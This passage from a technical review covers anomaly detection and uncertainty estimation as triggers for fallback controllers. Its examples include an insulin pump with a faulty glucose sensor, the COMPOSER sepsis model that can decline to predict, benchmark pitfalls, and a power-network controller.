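and the monitor triggers when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and engineers often set it to half the shift they want to detect. Here *k* is 1.4, so once the residual has settled, the sum grows by 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4 per step. Leaving noise aside, it passes a threshold of 70 after 50 steps, or four hours and ten minutes, when the sensor is about 50 mg/dL low. With a healthy sensor, random residuals alone would trigger this rule about every 14 hours. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer and detection even later. A CUSUM also cannot distinguish a drifting sensor from a model that is slightly wrong about this wearer, because both leave residuals with a steady bias.

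### Distances, reconstructions and densities

The methods described so far need someone to write down limits or a model. Nobody can do that for a camera image or a record with forty medical variables, so engineers measure how far an input lies from the training data. They usually measure this distance using a neural network's features, the numbers a hidden layer computes from the input.

The Mahalanobis distance takes a feature vector *z* and compares it with the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* of the training features:

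*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The covariance lets the distance account for features that normally move together. Take two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) has *d*² = 4.2, which is unremarkable. The point (2, −2) has the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but its *d*² is 80 because the two features almost never move in opposite directions. The formula treats the training data as a single elliptical cloud, so if the data form two clumps, such as days at work and days in bed, an input halfway between them gets a low *d*² even though the training data contain nothing like it.

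Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by storing training examples and scoring a new input by its distance to the closest or *k*-th closest one. Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, point out that these scores are too high for normal inputs from regions with few training examples, such as a wearer's rare but harmless long runs. Dividing the score by the typical distance between neighbours in that region reduces the problem.

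When measurements have many channels, averaging their distances can hide a fault in one of them. If one of eight channels is badly wrong and has a distance of 5, while the other seven have distances of 1 (illustrative numbers), the average is 1.5. A harmless window in which all eight channels are slightly noisy, each with a distance of 1.6, would score higher. In *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Yeh (2026) sorts the channel distances for each pair of windows before choosing the nearest neighbours, so that a few bad channels can determine the score. Yeh also uses the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of the first, because a repeated fault may closely match its earlier occurrence.

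An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input *x* into a few numbers and then reconstructs it as *x̂*. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². After training on normal data, the network should reconstruct normal inputs well and others badly. However, Moya-Mota and colleagues explain that a sufficiently powerful network can learn to copy any input, including anomalies. A stuck sensor, for example, produces a flat line, which is one of the easiest curves to copy. Their detector hides part of each window from the network and scores how well it predicts the hidden part from the rest.

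Engineers can combine these scores. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes a simulated particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. An autoencoder compresses each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to three, and a monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance of those three. When the distance exceeds a threshold, a slower controller takes over and adjusts the magnets by trial and error, starting from the learned controller's last recommendation. As one magnet moved up to a metre along the beamline, the distance and the reconstruction error both rose, although the monitor received only the beam profile. The simulation covered a single kind of fault, and Saxena and Scheinker leave users to calibrate the threshold.

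Density models estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of the training data and use −log *p*(*x*) as the score, so that improbable inputs score high. However, they can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to the data they were trained on. The Kalman example shows one reason. If each of a day's 288 residuals is divided by its expected size, the density is highest for a day on which all 288 are exactly zero, but this never happens in normal operation. On normal days the squares of the scaled residuals add up to about 288, nearly always between 216 and 360. A fault that replaced the sensor's readings with the filter's own predictions would produce the all-zero day, and the density model would give it the lowest possible score.

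Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more general reason. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *x* comes from a different source depends on the ratio of how common *x* is in that source to how common it is in the training data, and *p*(*x*) is only the denominator. In one experiment, as they made a density model of image features progressively worse at describing its training data, it got better at detecting unfamiliar images.

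### What time adds

A time series can be abnormal even when every value in it is normal. For example, a glucose reading of 170 mg/dL is normal an hour after lunch but unusual at four in the morning after a long fast. Moya-Mota and colleagues give the example of a deformed heartbeat with the same mean, variance and range as a healthy one. Checking values one at a time cannot detect such a heartbeat, so detectors for time series score windows of consecutive readings.

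Scoring readings in windows delays detection. If the pump's monitor uses the last 12 readings, or one hour, then 15 minutes after a fault begins only three of the 12 are affected, and the other nine dilute its effect on the score. Some detectors also wait for later data. Yeh gives each time step the average score of all the windows that contain it, and with 12-reading windows the last of these ends 55 minutes after the step. The score can still be used to review a recording, but it comes too late for deciding on the next dose. Scores can also stay high for too long. On one satellite recording, two of the components in Moya-Mota and colleagues' detector remained elevated after a 41-sample anomaly had ended, which in a controller would prolong the fallback.

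Missing values also carry information. A glucose sensor that drops out several times in an hour may be coming loose, so the readings between the gaps are less trustworthy. In hospitals, the gaps reflect human decisions, because doctors order a blood test when they are worried. A model can learn to treat the fact that a test was ordered as a warning sign, and then fail at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

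### COMPOSER, a sepsis model with an "indeterminate" label

Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good test of these ideas because hospital records are full of gaps, errors and local habits. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) built COMPOSER, a model that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours. It can label an hour "indeterminate" instead of giving an estimate. They developed and tested it on records of 515,720 patients (the methods section counts encounters, so one person may appear more than once) from intensive care units and emergency departments in two US hospital systems.

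COMPOSER works in three steps, starting from 40 variables such as heart rate, temperature and blood tests. It first shrinks each measurement towards the average as it ages, at a rate learned separately for each variable. At the initial rate, before training adjusts it, a fresh value counts in full, a day-old value at 54% and a three-day-old value at about 9%. This lets the model use a measurement's age without exploiting how often staff take measurements. A small network then compresses the result into a feature vector.

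The second step decides whether to answer. COMPOSER stores two sets of feature vectors from the training data, one from hours with sepsis approaching and one from hours without. It measures how atypical a vector is by its cosine similarity to the others in a set (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), adding up the similarities and reversing the sign. It then calculates, for each set,

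*p* = stored examples at least as atypical as the new one ÷ all examples in the set

If a set held 1,000 examples and 30 of them were at least as atypical as the new patient, *p* would be 0.03. COMPOSER accepts the hour if *p* is above 0.05 for either set. Otherwise, it labels the hour "indeterminate". Only accepted hours reach the third step, the network that calculates the risk of sepsis.

This is a form of conformal calibration, which usually guarantees that at most about 5% of familiar cases should fail if the data are exchangeable. Shashikumar and colleagues searched for the limits on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, with extra weight on not missing sepsis, and stored only examples within those limits. An ordinary new patient is not exchangeable with examples selected this way, so the guarantee does not apply. COMPOSER rejected between 14% and 25% of all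 hours.

The model rejected, as indeterminate, a smaller share of the most important hours, those when sepsis was approaching. In intensive care, it rejected 12.4–13.9% of these hours, compared with 24.6–27.8% of the others. In emergency departments, the figures were 6.5–9.9% and 13.6–16.1%. Typically, about 1% of the patients with sepsis had all their relevant hours rejected.

Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network at the second hospital system, which had supplied no training data. At the first system, they compared it with a commercial alert from the software company Epic. A false alarm here is a sepsis warning for a patient who did not develop sepsis within 48 hours.

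| Setting | Compared with | False alarms per patient-hour, other model | False alarms per patient-hour, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second system, intensive care | Plain network | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Second system, emergency | Plain network | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| First system, intensive care | Commercial alert | 0.132 | 0.029 |
| First system, emergency | Commercial alert | 0.05 | 0.047 |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, the difference shown in the top row amounts to about six false alarms an hour versus fewer than one. In the first system's emergency department, the commercial alert's result was close to COMPOSER's, and a larger share of its alarms were correct (35.9% against 20.8%), but COMPOSER ranked patients by risk better.

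In intensive care at the second system, false alarms fell by 85%, but the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because that share should have risen to about two thirds if both models had caught the same cases of sepsis. Either COMPOSER also gave far fewer true alarms than the plain network, or the two measures count alarms differently, so the 85% figure should be treated with some caution.

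The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of abstaining. The plain network lacks both the ageing of measurements and the "indeterminate" label, so either could explain the improvement. Some reduction in alarms is automatic, because a rejected hour cannot raise one. Because the evaluation used stored records, no doctor responded to an "indeterminate" label. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low risk score. Only use in a hospital could answer this question about the fallback.

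### Why no detector works everywhere

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) proves a mathematical limit on all these methods. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal training data, can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, whatever the normal and abnormal data are. Detection is not learnable in this sense when the two kinds of data may overlap.

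Suppose, for example, that 2% of a glucose sensor wearer's true readings lie between 55 and 70 mg/dL. If sensor faults never produce readings in that range, the best monitor accepts them. If nearly all faults produce such readings, the best monitor rejects them. The training data contain only normal readings, so they are identical in both cases. Any algorithm therefore builds the same monitor in both, and that monitor is wrong in one of them, no matter how many normal readings are added to the training data.

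Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, Fang and colleagues show that detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if there are finitely many possible inputs. They also identify favourable cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and conclude that different applications need different detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) softens the result by, roughly, letting the amount of data needed depend on the case instead of requiring one amount to suffice for all. Several of the negative results then become positive, although an engineer would still not know in advance how much data is enough.

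Li and colleagues raise a more practical objection to detectors that reuse the features or confidence of a model trained for another task, because such a model learns only what its task requires. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. Its AUC was 0.537. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped.

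Even when the useful features exist, they are hard to identify. In tests with four larger networks, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. A glucose forecaster would have the same problem, because its training does not reward retaining a faint noise pattern that marks a failing sensor if the pattern does not help it forecast.

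Li and colleagues also question the goal of detecting every unfamiliar input, because a good model should cope with modest changes and a monitor that triggers on all of them wastes that ability. If the pump's forecasts are accurate for a new wearer with unusual habits, abstaining only exposes that person to a worse controller. This is a strong argument against treating a high anomaly score as proof that the model is failing, but a monitor can still use the score as a clue. Sinha and colleagues do this in their drone framework. They assume nothing about the score's quality and calibrate it against recorded perception failures, so a score that predicts failures poorly makes the system more cautious rather than less safe.

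### Benchmarks and current results

For years, published comparisons of time-series detectors were largely unreliable. Moya-Mota and colleagues summarize the main evidence for this. Wu and Keogh showed that the standard datasets contained wrong labels, anomalies that were trivial to detect, and anomalies that tended to come at the end of the recording. Kim and colleagues showed that point adjustment, a common scoring rule, could rank randomly generated anomaly scores above published detectors.

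Point adjustment counts a whole anomaly as detected if the detector flags any single step of it. In a recording of 2,000 steps with one anomaly lasting 100 steps, a detector that flags 5% of steps at random has a 99.4% chance of flagging the anomaly at least once. Detectors are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are anomalous with the share of anomalous steps that are flagged. The random detector's F1 is about 0.05 without adjustment and about 0.68 with it. The effect on real detectors can be nearly as large. On a set of satellite data, the detector in *CRAFTIIF* (2026) has an F1 of 0.295 without adjustment and 0.898 with it.

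A more careful benchmark, TSB-AD, appeared in 2024. Liu and Paparrizos inspected its 1,070 series from 40 datasets by hand. Its main measure, VUS-PR, averages performance over all thresholds and a range of timing tolerances. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of anomalous steps, which *PaAno+* (2026) gives as 5% for the multichannel test series. The table lists published results on those 180 series beside those Moya-Mota and colleagues obtained when they ran the methods themselves.

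| Detector | Basis of the score | Published | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Prediction of hidden segments, plus distance to normal windows | – | 0.52 |
| VACE | Distance in learned features | 0.48 | – |
| KAN-AD | Forecast error | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| MMPAD (Yeh) | Distance between raw windows | 0.35 | – |
| Principal component analysis | Deviation from a linear summary of the data | 0.31 | 0.27 |
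| TimesNet | Reconstruction error | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Learned associations between time steps | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Principal component analysis, which is more than a century old, beats one of the most cited deep detectors by a wide margin. The best recent methods clearly outperform both, and most of them compare learned features with a stored set of normal windows. But TimesNet's score doubled when a different team ran it, so small differences in reported scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

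Detectors' scores also vary widely around their averages. Moya-Mota and colleagues compared six leading detectors, and all six had a median score of at most 0.16 on one group of series and at least 0.71 on two others. According to the surveys reviewed in *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), no detector suits all data. An engineer therefore learns more from testing three simple detectors on recordings from the machine itself than from the ranking.

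*Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) follows the TSB-AD protocol and describes its setting as offline, meaning that the detector has the complete recording before it scores anything, and even the data scaling uses future values. A detector used in control, such as on a pump, has only past data. VUS-PR also gives no credit for triggering before the model does harm, which the miss rate of an abstaining system measures.

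### Readings that are wrong but plausible

Every method above looks for unusual inputs, but some false readings look normal. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. The fault came from one production line and affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. Abbott found the problem through internal testing. By then it had received worldwide reports of 736 severe adverse events (57 in the US) and seven deaths (none in the US) potentially associated with the fault.

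The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* classifies the recall as the most serious type and reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. According to the notice, people who trust incorrect low readings over an extended period may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin.

Most of the detectors in this section would miss a sensor that reads 50 mg/dL too low (an illustrative figure) from the moment the wearer puts it on. A true value of 170 appears as 120, which passes any range check. Changes from one reading to the next are correct, so the rate check passes too. A Kalman filter that starts from the sensor's first reading begins with the same error, so its later predictions differ little from the readings. Feature distances are small because the training data contain thousands of hours at around 120. If the filter still holds an estimate from the previous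 sensor, it has one chance to detect the jump, at the changeover.

An automated pump would make the fault harder to notice. By steering the reading towards a target of 120 mg/dL, it would hold the wearer's true glucose at 170, and the record would look like excellent control. If the sensor instead read 50 mg/dL too high, the pump would hold true glucose at 70, on the edge of hypoglycemia. That fault has also occurred. In July 2024 Abbott recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors because a small number could read too high, and the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* records two injuries and no deaths.

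The remedy in both recalls is for patients to check with a finger-stick meter whenever the sensor reading does not match their symptoms or expectations. This relies on the wearer to notice a problem, so it works poorly for someone who is asleep or who feels nothing at 170 mg/dL. Scheduled meter checks would not depend on symptoms, but if they were 12 hours apart, a bad sensor could give the pump wrong readings for up to 12 hours.

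Measuring ketones, which build up when the body has too little insulin, might help between checks. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable device that continuously measures both glucose and ketones. If ketones rise while the pump is withholding insulin because the glucose reading looks normal, the wearer has a reason to check with the meter. Both measurements come from one device, though, so a manufacturing fault could affect them together.

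## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is

A monitor can examine the prediction as well as the input. The forecaster or controller must then produce, along with its usual output, an estimate of how wrong the prediction may be. Engineers can get this estimate in several ways, and the choice matters most on inputs unlike the training data.

### Predicted variances and quantiles

The simplest method gives a neural network two outputs, a forecast *μ* and a variance *σ*². During training, the network minimises

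½ log *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² ÷ (2*σ*²)

where *y* is the value that the sensor later measures. A small variance makes the second term large whenever the forecast is wrong, and a large variance raises the first term. Suppose the pump's forecasts for a certain kind of evening have squared errors that average 100 (an illustrative figure). The loss is then lowest at *σ*² = 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 16 mg/dL.

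Other networks predict quantiles directly. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten. A network learns it by minimising the pinball loss, which adds 0.9 for every mg/dL by which the outcome exceeds the predicted quantile and 0.1 for every mg/dL by which the outcome falls below it. The two penalties balance when one outcome in ten is above the prediction. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% interval, which need not be symmetrical. An asymmetrical interval suits glucose because an unannounced meal can push it far above the forecast.

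Neither loss constrains the network on inputs absent from the training data, so the predicted variance can be far too small there. If steady nights were the easiest to forecast, the network has learned to output a small variance for any flat glucose curve, including one from a stuck sensor. Kendall and Gal observed the same weakness with images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). On images unlike the training set, the predicted noise stayed about the same, while a separate estimate of the networks' own uncertainty rose considerably.

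### Ensembles and the variance decomposition

An ensemble provides such a separate estimate. Engineers train several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Where the data determine the answer, the networks give similar forecasts. Elsewhere they can differ widely. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for splitting the variance of the combined forecast *ŷ* for an input *x*, where *θ* stands for the weights of one member:

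Var(*ŷ* | *x*) = E_θ[Var(*ŷ* | *x*, *θ*)] + Var_θ(E[*ŷ* | *x*, *θ*])

The first term, the average of the members' predicted variances, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of their forecasts, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Here is the calculation for a three-member ensemble on the pump, with illustrative numbers. In every row, the members predict variances of 90, 100 and 110.

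| Situation | Forecasts (mg/dL) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 118, 120, 122 | 100 | 2.7 | 102.7 | 10.1 |
| Long run, rare in training | 90, 120, 150 | 100 | 600 | 700 | 26.5 |
| New wearer, true average 80 | 119, 120, 121 | 100 | 0.7 | 100.7 | 10.0 |

After the long run, the average forecast is 120 and the members deviate from it by −30, 0 and 30, so the average squared deviation is 600. The 90% interval grows from about ±17 to about ±44 mg/dL, which is too wide to justify a large dose.

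Three ensemble members give only a rough estimate of this variance. If the forecasts of independently trained networks were normally distributed, the sample variance of three of them would be less than a tenth of the true variance about one time in ten, even with the usual correction for small samples.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that what disagreement measures also depends on which prediction the controller uses. Suppose three members forecast 90, 120 and 150, and the true average outcome after the run is 90. Picking one member at random gives a squared error of 0, 900 or 3,600, which averages 1,500. Using the average forecast of 120 gives a squared error of 900. The difference, 600, equals the epistemic variance. Disagreement therefore measures the error that averaging removes, and the error that remains may be larger or smaller than the error removed.

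### Dropout, Gaussian processes and evidential networks

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to train and run as one network, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If engineers leave dropout on after training and run the same input 50 times, they get 50 slightly different predictions and can use the spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

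A Gaussian process makes distance from the training data part of the formula. The designer chooses a function *k* that sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should vary together, usually less the farther apart the inputs are. The variance of the forecast at a new input *x*\* is

*k*(*x*\*, *x*\*) − *k*\*ᵀ(*K* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*k*\*

where *K* contains the values of *k* for all pairs of training inputs, *k*\* contains those between the new input and each training input, *σ*² is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. Take a single training example, a variance of 400 before any data, and a noise variance of 100 (illustrative numbers). At the training input itself, the variance is 400 − 400² ÷ 500 = 80. With the common bell-shaped *k*, it rises to 282 at one length scale away, and at three it is practically back to 400. This is the behaviour that a predicted variance lacks.

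However, a year of five-minute readings gives 105,120 training inputs and a matrix with 11 billion entries, so large problems need approximations. The variance formula also doesn't include outcomes, so once the designer has fixed *k* and the noise, a very wrong forecast does not raise the variance for the next similar input.

Evidential networks are meant to give both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. In deep evidential regression, a network outputs a forecast and three further numbers, *ν*, *α* and *β*, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances:

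- aleatoric variance = *β* ÷ (*α* − 1)
- epistemic variance = *β* ÷ (*ν*(*α* − 1))

The number *ν* acts like a count of the observations behind the forecast. If the aleatoric variance is 100, then *ν* = 50 gives an epistemic variance of 2, and *ν* = 0.5 gives 200.

In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) compared dropout and evidential outputs on five-minute glucose data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. The table gives the results for forecasts up to 30 minutes ahead. A forecast is in the no-risk zone if it is close enough to the later sensor reading for safe clinical decisions. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual interval coverage. The rank correlation is 1 if larger uncertainty always goes with larger error, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

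| Model | No-risk zone | Calibration error | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer network with dropout | 96.8% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Transformer network with evidential outputs | 96.8% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 95.5% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The two networks forecast about equally well, but the evidential outputs were far better than dropout for identifying bad forecasts, and even the linear model beat dropout at this. The comparison is unfair to dropout, though, because its spread covers only the network's own uncertainty. Tan and McBeth did not add a noise term to it, while the other two models include one. They also trained on the first 60% of each person's record and tested on the last 20%, so the result does not show how well the models would work for a new wearer.

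The evidential split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is much less trustworthy than the total. Training data contain one outcome for each glucose history, so they show how widely outcomes spread but not why. For example, when *α* = 3, setting *β* = 200 and *ν* = 1 makes the aleatoric and epistemic variances both 100, while setting *β* = 320 and *ν* = 4 makes them 160 and 40. Both settings predict exactly the same distribution of outcomes, so no amount of data of this kind can favour one over the other. The choice depends instead on a penalty term that the designer added to the loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting epistemic values are relative, not absolute.

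Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that a wide class of evidential methods for classification fits a target that does not depend on the size of the training set. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore stays above zero even with unlimited data, when it should shrink to zero. In their view, these networks are in effect detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and a faithful estimate needs variation between models, such as several networks trained on resampled data. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), evidential networks also stop learning from examples to which they assign no evidence, even though those examples most need correcting. A monitor can still use the evidential output as a relative score to rank inputs if the designer sets the threshold from data. The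 designer should not read the score as a variance in (mg/dL)², or reuse the threshold for a retrained network.

### Ensemble members that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal errors they all share. For the new wearer in the ensemble table, the true average is 80 mg/dL and all three forecasts are about 40 mg/dL too high, yet the epistemic variance is only 0.7. The members share their training data, their architecture and usually their training penalties, which makes them more likely to make the same errors.

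Jiménez and colleagues show this on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. The usual penalties favour smooth functions, so the networks in their ensemble failed to follow the oscillations. There, the aleatoric estimate was far too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low. This happens because the variance that minimises the loss is the average squared error, which is the noise variance plus the square of any systematic error. With a noise variance of 100 and a shared error of 40, the networks learn a variance of 100 + 1,600 = 1,700.

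A monitor that uses total uncertainty can tolerate that mistake, because 1,700 would trigger it regardless of the label. But the networks can learn the larger variance only if the error also occurs in the training data. The new wearer's error is absent from that data, so both terms stay small.

Ensembles also miss some of the variance. A different sample of patients would have produced different networks, but an ordinary ensemble trains all its members on the same sample. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. They found that an ordinary ensemble of ten reproduced only the variation that comes from random starting weights and example order. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that ensembles capture only this variation, but find that it makes up most of the epistemic uncertainty in a range of classification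 tasks, which would explain why ensembles work so well in practice. Their theory assumes that the model can represent the truth, so it does not cover shared systematic errors. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts that ensembles of language models capture a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as the models get larger, but this is little help for the small network in a pump. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge.

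Models that forecast glucose can share an error about insulin. Automated controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so in their records more insulin goes together with higher glucose. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) reports that in simulation both deep and linear forecasters reversed the effect of background insulin. Ten networks trained on such records could all forecast, with hardly any disagreement, that a higher background rate raises glucose. Their forecasts might still be accurate while the old controller is in use, because it keeps producing the same pattern. The error would matter once a new controller used the forecasts to choose doses.

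*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a controller that uses a learned model to search for the action with the best predicted result will favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Its remedy is to penalise or avoid actions on which the models in an ensemble disagree. This works for errors that differ between the models, but the controller can still exploit an error they share.

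### Calibration of ready-made forecasters

Time-series foundation models are large forecasters trained on many unrelated series, so users can apply them to a new series without further training. They are attractive for monitoring because nearly all of them supply quantiles or sample forecasts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models and found them better calibrated than two baselines, with no general tendency to be over- or underconfident.

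*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports less favourable results from a larger test, covering 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. The 80% intervals of one model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes. Another model, Chronos-2, produced 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic data that contained 77% of outcomes. Averaging across forecast steps can also hide errors, because intervals that are too wide five minutes ahead can offset ones that are too narrow an hour ahead. Measuring each step separately raised the average calibration error by 40%.

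Coverage errors at high and low forecasts can also cancel out in the overall average. When one model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile, instead of 10%. When another predicted congestion, 29% of traffic speeds exceeded its 90% quantile, where 10% should have. A pump's glucose forecaster with the same defect could have the right interval coverage overall and still be overconfident when it forecasts low glucose, which is when the wearer most needs the warning.

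Users can correct some of this miscalibration without retraining by relabelling the quantiles. If only 77% of past outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals, the correction substitutes a wider pair of quantiles that did contain 90%. On the Seattle data, this raised the coverage of later forecasts to 91%. Across all models, the correction removed 37% of the calibration error averaged over all forecasts, but only 19% of the error measured separately at each step and 15% of the error measured by both step and predicted value. The same relabelling applies to every forecast, so it cannot widen the intervals for low glucose while narrowing them for high glucose.

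### Which uncertainty should trigger the fallback

Even if aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could be separated perfectly, a monitor's designer would still have to decide which to use. Suppose the model and the fallback face the same random outcomes, with variance *A*. Their expected squared errors are then *A* + *E* for the model and *A* + *F* for the fallback, where *E* and *F* are the avoidable parts. Abstaining helps only if *E* is greater than *F*, regardless of the value of *A*.

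Suppose a fallback has *F* = 150 (all numbers are illustrative). Before a possible meal, the noise is 600 and the model's avoidable error is 3, so abstaining would raise the expected error from 603 to 750. After an unusual run, the noise is 100 and the avoidable error is 400, so abstaining would lower the expected error from 500 to 250. A monitor that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 550 would make the wrong choice both times, abstaining before the meal but not after the run. The comparison changes if the fallback can reduce the noise or its consequences, for instance by asking the wearer whether a meal is coming.

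Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call avoidable error *regret*. They show that the best rule for answering as often as possible, while keeping both selective risk and average regret below chosen limits, is to abstain when (1 − *λ*)*A* + *λE* exceeds a threshold. Here *A* is aleatoric uncertainty, *E* is epistemic uncertainty, and *λ* is between ½ and 1. At *λ* = ½ this sum is equivalent to total uncertainty, and at *λ* = 1 it is epistemic uncertainty alone.

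They then tested 14 uncertainty methods on images that many people had labelled, because the spread of human answers gives a reference for the true randomness. On one set with about fifty labels per image, they ranked the methods by how well each identified regret and again by how well it detected unfamiliar images. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18 for images similar to the training set and 0.04 for very different ones. On a set of faces with age estimates, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method chosen because it detects unfamiliar inputs well may therefore be poor for deciding when to abstain. The tests used classifiers and age estimators rather than controllers. On most of the datasets, regret and total risk also ordered the images so similarly that separating them could bring little benefit.

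### A power network with an optimiser as its fallback

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, found the same mismatch between how unfamiliar an input is and how harmful it is, this time in a control problem. The main tests simulate a local electricity network with 907 connection points. Every hour, a learned controller sets 286 values for generators, batteries, capacitors and a transformer to keep costs low without exceeding limits on voltage and line loading.

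The controller learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. One network, the actor, chooses the settings. An ensemble of networks, the critics, forecasts the return, which is the sum of future rewards after penalties for exceeding limits. Each critic predicts quantiles of the return instead of a single value. Zhang's standard version runs each of its six critics several times with dropout, which gives a set of predicted distributions for every action.

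The epistemic score measures how much these distributions differ. At each quantile level, the monitor averages the predicted returns and squares each prediction's difference from that average. The score is the mean of these squares over all levels and predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that one critic predicts low, middle and high returns of −20, −17 and −14, and another predicts −26, −17 and −8. The averages are −23, −17 and −11. Each critic differs from them by 3, 0 and 3, so the score is (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6. The ordinary variance decomposition would give an epistemic variance of zero because both critics have the same mean, −17, whereas Zhang's score also detects their disagreement about the risk of a very bad result.

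If the score for the actor's chosen settings reaches a threshold, an optimiser takes over and uses a simplified model of the network to find the cheapest settings that satisfy the limits in the current hour. This fallback does not depend on what the actor has learned, but it plans only one step ahead and needs to know the network's state. On a real grid, falsified measurements could cause errors in the fallback too.

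Zhang tested the score under many unfamiliar conditions, including noisy or falsified measurements, load surges, lost solar power, and demand patterns from London households, and compared it with four simple novelty detectors applied to the actor's internal features. In the table, the AUC measures how well each score separated unfamiliar from familiar episodes. The other columns show how well each score ranked episodes by damage, meaning the reward lost and the extra penalties incurred relative to a reference controller.

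| Score | AUC | Rank correlation with lost reward | Rank correlation with extra penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' epistemic score | 0.97–0.99 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The simple detectors were useless for ranking the damage, although the AUC alone would give little reason to train an ensemble of critics instead. The detectors' correlations varied so much between trained models that the negative signs probably mean little. The critics probably rank the damage better because they predict the return itself. An odd demand pattern on a mild day leaves the network far from its limits, so the critics' predictions can agree on a good return even though the pattern is new. A distance in feature space is the same whether or not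 the difference affects the return.

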